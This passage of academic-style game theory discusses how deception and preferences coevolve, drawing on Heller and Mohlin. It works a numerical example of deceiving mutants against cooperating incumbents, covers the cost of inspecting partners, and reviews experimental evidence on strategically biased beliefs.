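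Heller and Mohlin let deception evolve together with preferences in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019). Players differ in cognitive sophistication, which is costly. In some matches, the more sophisticated player can mislead the other about their own preferences and intentions. In the rest, both players see each other's preferences. Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from a unilateral deviation is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

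Suppose that, in the running example, the ability to deceive lowers a mutant's payoff by k and works in a share s of its matches. When deception works, the mutant defects and earns 1 + g. Otherwise it cooperates, as an incumbent would, and earns 1. The mutant comes out ahead if sg is greater than k, so cooperation survives only if k is at least sg. With g = 0.5 and deception working one time in five, k has to be at least 0.1.

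Incumbents here recognise the mutant in 80% of matches, far above the threshold of 1/3 in the first calculation. That threshold applies to mutants that defect without knowing whether they have been recognised, and so lose when they have. A mutant that knows when it is safe to defect loses nothing in the matches where it is recognised. If the ability to deceive doesn't lower a mutant's payoff, cooperation fails however rarely deception works.

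Recognizing mutants may also require inspecting partners in a way that lowers an incumbent's payoff. An incumbent who skips the inspection avoids this loss and gives up almost nothing while mutants are rare. Unless others can see who inspects, such players spread until too few inspectors remain to keep defectors out.

Direct evidence that people hold false beliefs for strategic reasons is limited. Heller and Winter cite an experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang (2009), in which players' forecasts of their opponents' behaviour were systematically biased and less accurate than those of outside observers. That is consistent with their theory, but players might also misjudge opponents for reasons that bring them no advantage. As a sharper test, Heller and Winter propose asking players to predict the behaviour of both their own opponent and someone in the same role playing against another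 person. If beliefs serve a strategic purpose, the predictions about their own opponent should be less accurate.
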